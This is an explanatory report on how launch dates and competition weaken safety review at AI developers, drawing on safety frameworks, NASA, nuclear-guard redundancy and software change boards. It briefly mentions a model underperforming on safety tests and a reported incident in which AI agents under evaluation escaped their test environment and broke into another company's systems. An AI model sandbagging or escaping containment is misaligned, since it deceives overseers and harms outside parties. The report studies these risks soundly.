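# How release pressure affects safety review at AI developers

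## What review stages and release pressure are

Safety review at an AI developer is the set of checks a model goes through before the public or the developer's own staff can use it. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), test a new model for dangerous abilities, try to make it misbehave, add protections, and then ask a senior person or committee to approve the launch. Each of these checks is a *review stage*. *Release pressure* is anything that gives the people deciding a reason to avoid delay, such as an announced launch date or a competitor's new model. The two conflict late in a project, when a reviewer who has found a problem needs more time but the company has already promised others that it will launch by a certain date.

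Developers mostly wrote the rules for these checks themselves. Since September 2023 they have published the rules in *safety frameworks*, which state what safeguards dangerous capabilities require. California now requires large developers to have one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. All twelve companies promised some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR listed no conditions for holding back a release for Magic, Cohere or NVIDIA.

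### From the end of training to release

Review usually begins with capability tests, which in-house specialists run to measure whether a model could help someone do serious damage. At OpenAI this work belonged to the preparedness team, which OpenAI (2025) described as identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous new capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said the team still exists.

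OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's review procedure. Any model that could plausibly reach a danger threshold first goes through automated tests, each with a warning score that OpenAI set beforehand. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive," which may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The results go into a Capabilities Report. At this point the testers can warn of danger, but they cannot block a release.

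OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model even during development. Astra became the first model to reach Critical in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was already revising its rules by then, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

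Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier judgment. Someone therefore has to decide whether an update is big enough to review, and skipping the review is quicker. Google also sets an "alert threshold" ahead of each of its critical levels, to give a warning before the next full assessment is due.

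*Red teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Employees do some of it, and developers also bring in subject experts and outside organisations. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety groups evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before release. Such testing is largely at the developer's discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says only that the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat outsiders' findings as evidence or comment, and none of their frameworks gives outsiders a vote on release.

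Safety researchers and engineers then train the model to refuse certain requests, add automatic filters, limit who gets access and set up monitoring that can lead to bans. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI's staff record how well each protection works and how much risk remains. For a model at a critical level, Google also wants a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

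*Sign-off*, a named person's or committee's formal approval to proceed, is the stage where someone can stop the release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision, which the board can reverse. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and the group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

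Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only when Anthropic's case rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

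Google's approval process is harder to see from outside. Its framework leaves acceptance of the remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. A critic writing in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the framework's governance section thin and the whole framework still dependent on internal judgment.

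The developer publishes a *system card*, its report on testing and risks, when it launches a model. The card can't affect the decision to release, which has already been made, although knowing that a report must appear may make people more careful beforehand. After launch, the developer monitors how people use the model. At OpenAI, platform safety teams do this, enforce the usage rules and pass what they learn back to the researchers. Google combines automated systems with human reviewers. The company can still restrict or withdraw a model at this stage, but that now means taking something away from people who use it.

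Some checks happen after release for reasons other than pressure. OpenAI argues that monitoring suits some risks better than advance testing. Its example is influence campaigns, where the harm depends on how many accounts are involved and what they do over time. This argument is plausible for influence campaigns, but it would be a poor one for help with a biological weapon, where a single success would be catastrophic.

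Review also no longer happens only after training ends. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, *internal deployment* (use inside the company) and external deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Google asks for protections against misuse only before external release, but it also reviews high-risk internal use when a model might speed up AI research or undermine human control.

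### Where release pressure comes from

The simplest source of release pressure is a launch date. Once a company has announced an event or promised customers a product, every earlier delay leaves less time for the last stage of work, which tends to be review. Frequent releases add to the pressure. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and therefore needed tests that could keep up, with deeper studies only from time to time. Automated tests may well be the sensible answer, but the release schedule still shaped the review.

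Competition is the source of release pressure that developers discuss most openly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 had hurt its competitive position, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. Anthropic has changed its policy to account for competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to meet the strictest standards regardless of what others do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence.

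OpenAI has a narrower clause of the same kind, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can already do when it judges how much risk its own release adds.

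The argument is sound, because a safeguard on one model does little if people can easily switch to an equally capable model without it. But the argument is also convenient for the company making it, and each company judges for itself when it applies. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

Usage and revenue targets create less noticeable pressure because teams see them on a dashboard every day. A *feedback target* is a quantity that a team measures and tries to keep at a set level, such as a ship date, the number of daily users or a failure rate. When daily users fall, people look for something to change, and a pending safety fix that would make the product less appealing becomes one of the things they consider changing. Anthropic concedes that safety work can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and publishes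 its safety goals partly so that it will be embarrassed to miss them.

Investors contribute to all of these pressures. They have paid for chips and data centres because they expect growth, and a late model puts that growth in doubt. Outsiders can't easily establish how much this affects any single release decision. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

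All this pressure falls on whoever approves the release. A chief executive, for example, is responsible for the launch date, the revenue and the remaining risk. The arrangement is defensible because somebody has to weigh benefits against dangers, and a committee that considers only dangers might never approve anything. Its weakness is that the reviewers' finding then competes with the approver's other concerns.

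### Three questions about any stage

People who argue about whether a review "works" often mean different things. They may mean that the review finds the problem, that its findings change the decision, or that less harm results. A stage's *catch rate* is the share of real problems it finds. A stage is *binding* when its findings can delay, change or stop a release.

The answers multiply. Let *c* be the catch rate, *b* the share of findings on which the company acts, and *f* the share of those actions that really remove the danger. The share of problems that review eliminates is then

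*c* × *b* × *f*.

In an invented example with 100 real problems, *c* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.8, review eliminates 24 of the problems. More time for testing might raise *c* to 0.8 and the total to 32. If the company acted on only one finding in ten (*b* = 0.1), the same extra testing would raise the total only from about 5 to about 6. Adding testers therefore helps very little if the company ignores their findings, and giving a stage full power to block a release helps very little if it finds no problems.

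The formula is crude because it treats all problems as equally bad and ignores what happens before the review. Decision-makers are probably more willing to act on serious findings than on minor ones, and more willing to make fixes that take less time or money. A team that expects a strict reviewer may also fix faults before submitting anything, so the reviewer can do a lot of good while finding little and blocking nothing.

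Blocking a release may not reduce harm. Users may move to a rival's weaker model, or the company may release the same system a month later without fixing the fault. Delay also deprives people of any help the product would have given them.

### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

Harms that review prevents can't be counted, so its benefit is hard to measure, especially for the rare disasters that safety frameworks address. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that each release carried a 1% chance of such a disaster without review and a 0.5% chance with it. After twenty releases, the probability of having had no disaster would be about 82% without review and 90% with it. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence of whether review worked, even though review had halved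 the risk of each release.

Catch rates are easier to measure, but nobody knows the total number of faults in a model, so the share caught can't be calculated directly. One workaround is to have two groups test the same system. If outsiders find 20 faults and the company's red team had already found 12 of them, the red team's catch rate is roughly 60%. This estimate will usually be too high, because both groups tend to find the easy faults and miss the same hard ones. Anthropic has set a related goal of making its own red team better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

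Test results also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to draw them out. It separately lists the concern that a model might perform worse in a safety test than in real use. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective analysis. A low score may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the test was weak.

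The public record is also skewed. Outsiders learn of failed reviews from users, journalists and former employees, but they rarely hear about faults that reviewers caught before release. Press coverage therefore overstates how often review fails, by an unknown amount. Company documents have the opposite bias. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so readers see the approvals and seldom the refusals. Comparing models doesn't solve the problem, because developers review their most dangerous models most heavily, and those models could easily have more incidents despite the extra review.

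A count of how many launches reviewers delayed, how many objections leadership overruled, and what happened next would settle much of this, but companies seldom publish one. Anthropic provides some of this information in a public risk report every three to six months, in which it promises to disclose missed safety goals and noteworthy departures from the protections it had described. But the outside review it commissions about once a year covers only whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass that review every year with a process that never caught anything.

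Outside assessors with access to internal systems could help. OpenAI signed agreements with four in November 2026, among them METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms that Apollo announced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor would learn in conversation, for example, that somebody raised an objection in a meeting and then dropped it.

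## How a delivery target changes what an added review stage does

After a serious fault slips through, a company often adds a review stage. The new reviewers will probably find some problems that the earlier checks missed, but the stage takes time, and if the ship date doesn't move, that time has to come out of other work. Researchers in engineering, management, sociology and economics have described several ways this can cancel or even reverse the benefit of the new stage, drawing mostly on factories, ferries, spacecraft and ordinary software projects.

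### Two feedback loops

A feedback loop, such as a thermostat, has a target, a measurement of the distance from that target, and an action that closes the gap. A team that releases software or AI models runs at least two loops. In the delivery loop, the target is the ship date, the measurement is whether the team is on schedule, and the possible actions are working longer, dropping features or cutting tests. In the safety loop, the target is a tolerable number of harmful faults, the measurement is the harm that shows up after release, and the action is more careful checking.

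A team can measure delivery much better than safety. It gets a clear answer every day on whether it is late. It finds out about safety rarely, often months after the decision that mattered, and people may disagree about the cause. As an invented example, suppose that four in every hundred changes a team ships are dangerous, and that one in ten of those causes visible harm within a year. A hundred changes would give the team a hundred readings on delivery but an average of only 0.4 cases of visible harm. If checking became 20% worse, that average would rise to 0.48, and the team would need hundreds of such batches to tell the increase from luck.

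Effort therefore drifts towards delivery even if nobody decides that the date matters more than safety. Cutting an hour of testing makes the project less late today, but the harm is not yet visible. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen treated risk management as this kind of control problem, and wrote in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Testing is especially exposed because it often comes last. *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a DX company newsletter that summarises a research review, reports that studies most often found effects of time pressure in quality assurance.

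A company can improve how it measures safety. Some software teams track reliability with an error budget, which sets how much a service may fail before releases stop. Dangerous AI behaviour is harder to count because the worst outcomes are rare.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team makes 100 changes to a product, and 10 of them are dangerous. The team's own checks catch 60% of the dangerous changes, so 4 ship. The company then adds a review stage, and the new reviewers catch half of what the team missed, so only 2 ship.

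Suppose instead that the company adds the stage but keeps the date. The review takes a week from the team's testing time, so the team's checks now catch only 40% of the dangerous changes, and six reach the reviewers. The reviewers also have too little time because the project is running late, and they catch 20% of the six, or 1.2. The other 4.8 ship, which is more than the 4 that shipped before the review existed. If the company acts on only half of what the reviewers find, 5.4 ship.

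Let *t* be the share that the team catches, *r* the share of the remainder that reviewers catch, and *b* the share of the reviewers' findings on which the company acts. The number that ship is then

10 × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r* × *b*).

If a team's own checks catch 60% of problems before a review stage is added, the new stage does harm when more than 40% of problems get past both the team and the reviewers. If reviewers catch half of the problems that reach them and the company acts on everything they find, the team's checks could fall from 60% to 20% before the stage did any harm. If reviewers catch only 20%, the team's checks could fall only to 50%. A thorough review can therefore make up for much more neglect earlier on than a hurried one can.

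The comparison with 4 also assumes that the new stage made the team's checks worse. If the deadline would have cut them to 40% anyway, 6 dangerous changes would have shipped without the review, so even the squeezed review does some good. The comparison therefore depends on whether adding a stage weakens the earlier checks, which it could do by using up the team's time or by leading the team to expect that somebody else will find the faults.

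### Cutting corners to catch up

The management researchers Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen detailed case studies over a decade, in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors. In the model they present in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its *capability*, meaning how much it produces per hour. Capability grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and better methods, and it decays when they stop.

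A manager whose team is behind can ask people to work more or help them to work better. Working more gives results at once, but when people run out of spare hours, they take the time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises again because capability takes a while to decay. When it does decay, the team falls further behind, the manager applies more pressure, and people cut still more of the work that would have helped. Because output improves before it falls, the people involved learn the wrong lesson. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the *capability trap*.

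In one example, managers misread the results of increased pressure. They need six more hours of productive work per person each week, so they increase the pressure. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by skipping improvement work. The managers can't see the skipped work, so they conclude that pressure produced six hours of extra effort, three times the true figure, and that their staff had been slacking.

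One company in their research added review stages under these conditions. Its general manager wanted the best product development process in the industry and 50% more throughput within two years. The company spent millions on better design tools, compulsory project management software and "stage-gate" reviews, which are formal checks that a project must pass before its next phase. It also launched many new projects, expecting the new process to make everyone more productive. In most cases the effort had little effect. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers. The engineers said they had never had time to learn the tools and that the new process added to their work. They worked around it while appearing to follow it. "We had a due date and we did whatever it took to hit it," one of them said.

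The reviews also made people less willing to reveal problems. In every organisation that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared punishment. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known defects, hoping that someone else's would come out first and give everyone more time. A review that relies on what the team discloses can therefore catch far fewer problems, even if the reviewers are skilled and have plenty of time.

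It would count against the theory if firms under heavy pressure usually kept up their maintenance and training, or if cutting these hurt output immediately, since managers would then notice the mistake. The best evidence for the theory comes from the chemicals company Du Pont, which spent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders and still had less reliable plants. Du Pont trained staff with a game in which players could watch the trap develop over a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants that joined may already have had better managers, which could explain some of the difference. Case studies also can't show how common the trap is across companies.

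Escaping the trap is uncomfortable for a company with a launch date. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, though pumps eventually ran for 58 months between failures, up from 12. Repenning and Sterman did not test whether review stages bring gains similar to those from better maintenance. But their account implies that a company adding a stage should do the opposite of what the company with the stage-gate reviews did: move the date or drop some work, and expect to ship less for a while.

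### How a lower standard comes to look normal

Standards can also slip when nobody is hiding anything. Rasmussen pictured people at work in a space with three edges, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is unsafe. Managers push away from financial failure and tired workers move away from the unbearable workload, so on average everyone moves towards the unsafe edge. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort and cause no trouble.

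Extra layers of protection make the third edge harder to see. When several defences guard against the same accident, someone can skip one without any visible effect, because the others still work. Rasmussen argued that such defences tend to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts other people have taken, and nobody knows all of them. He traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, harbour facilities, scheduling and docking, each of which made sense to the department that made it.

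In the worked example, a good new review would hide the team's decline in this way. Even if the team's checks slipped from 60% to 30%, fewer dangerous changes would ship than before the company added the stage. The company would see an improvement and have no reason to look at the team's checks until the review also went wrong.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them and use up the extra room. He thought safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. A review stage could help show that limit by measuring how well the earlier checks work. If reviewers planted known faults every month and reported how many the team found, the team would have regular evidence about safety to weigh against the daily news about the schedule.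 Such a stage might help even if it never blocked a release.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The Space Shuttle's booster rockets had O-rings, seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Over several years, engineers openly recorded that the O-rings were eroding. But each shuttle came back safely, and people came to treat the erosion as acceptable, which Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*. Meanwhile, repeated delays to the launch schedule reversed the burden of proof, so that objectors had to show a flight was unsafe, where engineers had once had to show it was safe.

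On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the forecast was below freezing. The launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. The 24 earlier shuttle missions had all returned safely, but there would be about a 38% chance of that even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster.

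Vaughan argued that NASA's managers followed their procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe, rather than knowingly risking lives to keep to the schedule. That kind of mistake is harder to fix with another review stage than a shortage of time is, because new reviewers who inherit the same records and the same idea of what counts as normal will approve the same things, however long they have.

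Evidence that managers privately expected a disaster would count against Vaughan's explanation. The teleconference also fits it a little awkwardly, because some engineers saw the danger that night and said so, which means the risk had not come to look normal to everybody. Their finding had no power to stop the launch, so *b* in the worked example was zero.

The evidence for drift and normalisation is also limited because researchers developed both ideas from accidents, and anyone who looks back from an accident will find warnings that people ignored. Few investigators study organisations that drift without an accident or those that hold steady. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That suggests the pattern is common, but it doesn't show how often it ends in disaster. A fair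 test would track safety margins at many organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents.

### Why several checkers may each check less

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that Norman explains in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The added protection may share a weakness with the existing protection, as when a single accident cut all of a DC-10 airliner's supposedly independent hydraulic lines. People may take less care when they know that others are checking too, which Sagan called *shirking*. People who feel safer may also take bigger risks.

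Norman, who writes about the psychology of design, illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the large number of reviewers was part of the reason. Shared error is an equally plausible explanation, because reviewers who all work from the same faulty drawing will miss the same fault even if each of them looks hard.

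Norman adds a fourth problem, which may be the most relevant to a company with a launch date. The most dedicated workers are the ones who bypass a safety rule when it gets in the way of the work, because they care most about finishing on time.

A backup can also introduce a new danger. The American air force once kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could confirm whether it had been attacked. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post on Arms Control Wonk, retells Sagan's account of how the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, it might have caused the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

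How much shirking matters depends on how fast each checker's effort falls as the number of checkers grows. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, set out Sagan's numbers and tried some others. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead had each guard lose 15% or 5% of their remaining effectiveness with every addition. He also tried a case in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each guard becomes 20% better with every addition, up to ten guards. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under these assumptions.

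| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% | Each gains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Only Sagan's assumption produces a collapse. Bunn thought that assumption implausible because many sites employ large guard forces and evidently find them worth having, but he also pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the earlier warnings about redundancy went too far.

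In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's three reasons into a computer simulation and found that shirking alone wasted effort but did not leave a site less secure. That result depends heavily on the simulated managers, who keep hiring guards until security recovers. The simulation assumes that when the guard force is 20% above normal size, each guard is 70% as effective, which leaves the force at 84% of its original strength (1.2 × 0.7). The site becomes stronger than it was only when the force is nearly three-quarters larger than normal. A company that adds one review stage and then stops could end up with weaker review than it started with.

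Adding checkers can also make each one more effective. Bunn reports that some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run away from an attack because they expected to lose. With more colleagues, they might have stayed and fought. Similarly, a reviewer who stays silent because they expect leadership to overrule a lone objection might speak up if they had more colleagues. A larger group can also require two people to agree on anything critical. How a company expands matters too. Bunn cites evidence that some plants, ordered to improve security quickly after 2001, overworked their existing guards or hired new ones with less screening and training.

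Reviewers probably shirk least when each has a named responsibility and doesn't know what the others concluded. Shared errors are least likely when the new reviewers use different tests from the old ones. To settle the matter, Bunn suggested running mock attacks against guard forces of different sizes and comparing the results. He wanted people independent of the guards to design the exercises, because guards would be reluctant to find that they had been shirking. AI developers could run a similar test by varying the number of reviewers and planting faults for them to find.

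### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School studied when programmers who cannot meet a deadline will admit it and when they will quietly do worse work. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), describes one of his examples, a team that was running late installing software at a new factory. The team took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, at a time when its own part in the failure would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

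*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which two developers work for a manager who can't detect shortcuts. Each developer has a probability *p* of getting an impossible deadline, and one who gets it must either report a delay or take a shortcut. Reporting a delay damages a developer's career only if the other developer appears to be on time. A shortcut harms the company's reputation, which hurts both developers.

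In their experiments, Basten and colleagues set the career penalty at 4 and the loss from one shortcut at 2. A developer who has an impossible deadline and expects the other developer to be honest loses 4 by reporting the delay, but only if that colleague had an achievable deadline, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The developer therefore loses less on average by being honest when 4 × (1 − *p*) is less than 2, which is when *p* is above one half. More generally, the threshold is 1 minus the loss from a shortcut divided by the career penalty. Austin predicted that developers would take a shortcut at every impossible deadline when *p* is below the threshold and at none when it is above, because being late would then be too common to be embarrassing.

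He therefore advised managers to plan with realistic estimates but give developers separate, tighter deadlines that people often miss. Adding slack, the usual remedy, makes missed deadlines rarer and so more shameful.

A weak point of the model is that a team in which everyone cuts corners can stay that way no matter how many deadlines are impossible. A developer who expects a colleague to take shortcuts also expects that colleague to always look punctual, so the developer loses at least 4 by being honest and at most 3 by taking a shortcut. Austin assumed that the two would settle on the outcome that was better for both.

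Basten and colleagues ran the first laboratory test, with German students who had taken a software development course. In one experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options, and in another, 124 wrote simple web pages. The theoretical threshold was 50% in both experiments. The right-hand column shows the number of shortcuts divided by the total number of tasks, including those with achievable deadlines.

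| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Shortcuts when the deadline was impossible | Shortcuts among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Writing web pages | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Students with an impossible deadline were less likely to take shortcuts when such deadlines were common, as Austin had predicted, but shortcuts never disappeared and there was no sharp drop at 50%. Basten and colleagues concluded that time pressure can help quality, but the right-hand column gives that conclusion much less support. In the second experiment, where students did real programming, the share of all work that contained a shortcut rose from 26% to 36% as impossible deadlines went from 40% to 90%. People who use a product care about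 the total number of faults in it, so this result is, if anything, evidence against the policy. The participants were also students playing for about 16 euros, with no careers at stake.

An AI developer could apply Austin's advice only to internal deadlines. Once it has announced a launch date to customers and investors, missing that date is embarrassing no matter how often its teams miss internal targets.

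Austin's model also helps to explain when a review stage would change behaviour. Its developers take shortcuts because nobody can see them. Suppose that reviewers find half of all shortcuts, and that getting caught is as bad for a developer as missing a deadline. The expected loss from a shortcut rises from 2 to 4, and a developer who expects honest colleagues does at least as well by reporting a delay, however many deadlines are impossible. If a hurried review finds only one shortcut in ten, the expected loss is 2.4, and the developer does as well by reporting a delay only when 40% or more of deadlines are impossible. A thorough review would thus prevent shortcuts as well as catch them, but it would do much less of both if the company cut the time for it. Penalizing developers for faults found in review is risky, though, because such penalties also produced the liars' club.

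### What the evidence shows about AI developers

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models. As far as they know, they are the first to do so at length. They look for four conditions that earlier researchers found in organisations that drifted into disaster: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, an internal structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers who become too close to those they oversee.

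Barkett and colleagues believe that all four exist in AI development. Companies compete to release first, so people who want to wait have to justify the delay. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, the next release is easier to approve. Safety teams, product teams and leadership work apart from one another. And the companies write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration, and congressional investigators found that the agency's managers had overruled its engineers.

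The evidence for the comparison is thin, consisting mainly of earlier theoretical work, the companies' published policies, and public statements by safety researchers who left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. People who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff. Barkett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident is strong evidence that containment failed, but it doesn't show whether staff had gradually come to accept the risk.

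Barkett and colleagues write that they have no "smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof". The departures and the changes to safety frameworks would look much the same if the companies were learning as they went. They also concede that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, and that an eroded O-ring is much easier to inspect than a flaw in an AI model.

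One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising risk is to check what prompts it to revise its safety rules. Learning should lead to changes after new information about safety, while normalising risk should lead to looser rules after moves by competitors. Nobody has yet run this test on the full set of revisions. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do would count towards normalisation, since the company gave competition as the reason. But Anthropic announced the change and argued for it in public, whereas NASA's standard for O-rings slipped without anybody deciding that it should. An open change looks more like a deliberate trade-off, the sort of explanation that Vaughan rejected for *Challenger*.

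Published rules may also fail to show how a delivery target affects review, because the stage-gate reviews that engineers worked around remained the official process throughout. A better record would show how long each review was supposed to take, how long it took, and what the reviewers had not finished when the company released the model.

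## Software teams: change approval boards, stability measures and error budgets

Software companies keep fuller records of their reviews than AI developers have published. Their systems log every change to a live product, who approved it and whether something broke afterwards, so anyone with access to the logs can look for signs that review made a difference. Google also uses its record of failures to decide when a team may release.

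### Approval boards at British financial firms

Many large companies send risky changes to a *change advisory board*, a committee that assesses and schedules each change and decides whether it goes ahead. After a decade of serious IT failures at financial firms, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied how well firms managed such changes. It collected data from 23 retail, wholesale and insurance firms on more than 1 million changes they made to live systems in 2019, and counted how many caused an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption or a drop in quality.

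| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | 1.5% |

A major change is one the firm considers high-risk or high-impact, and it usually needs the board's approval. Excluding major changes, the average would be about 1.4%. The percentages are approximate because the FCA puts the year's incidents at 13,767 in one place and at nearly 20,000 in another.

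Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards act more as "flight control", which presumably means keeping changes from colliding, than as a check on whether a change is sound.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a board catches dangerous changes. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes and rejects 10, about the most that the FCA's figure allows. Of the 90 that go ahead, 3.8%, or 3.4, cause an incident. If all 10 rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board caught 10 of the 13.4 dangerous changes, or 75%. If it picked the 10 at random, it caught about 10% of them. Only the boards that rejected nothing look clearly weak, and even they may have sent changes back for more work or made teams prepare more carefully.

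The gap between 3.8% and 1.6% doesn't show that boards failed, either. The changes that get the most review are the riskiest, as with AI developers' models, so they would fail more often even if the review were excellent. People from the firms blamed the failures on complexity and the difficulty of splitting up major changes. Some larger firms said regulatory changes were especially hard to split because of their fixed deadlines. A fairer test would compare changes that barely qualified as major with those that barely didn't, but the FCA's averages don't allow this.

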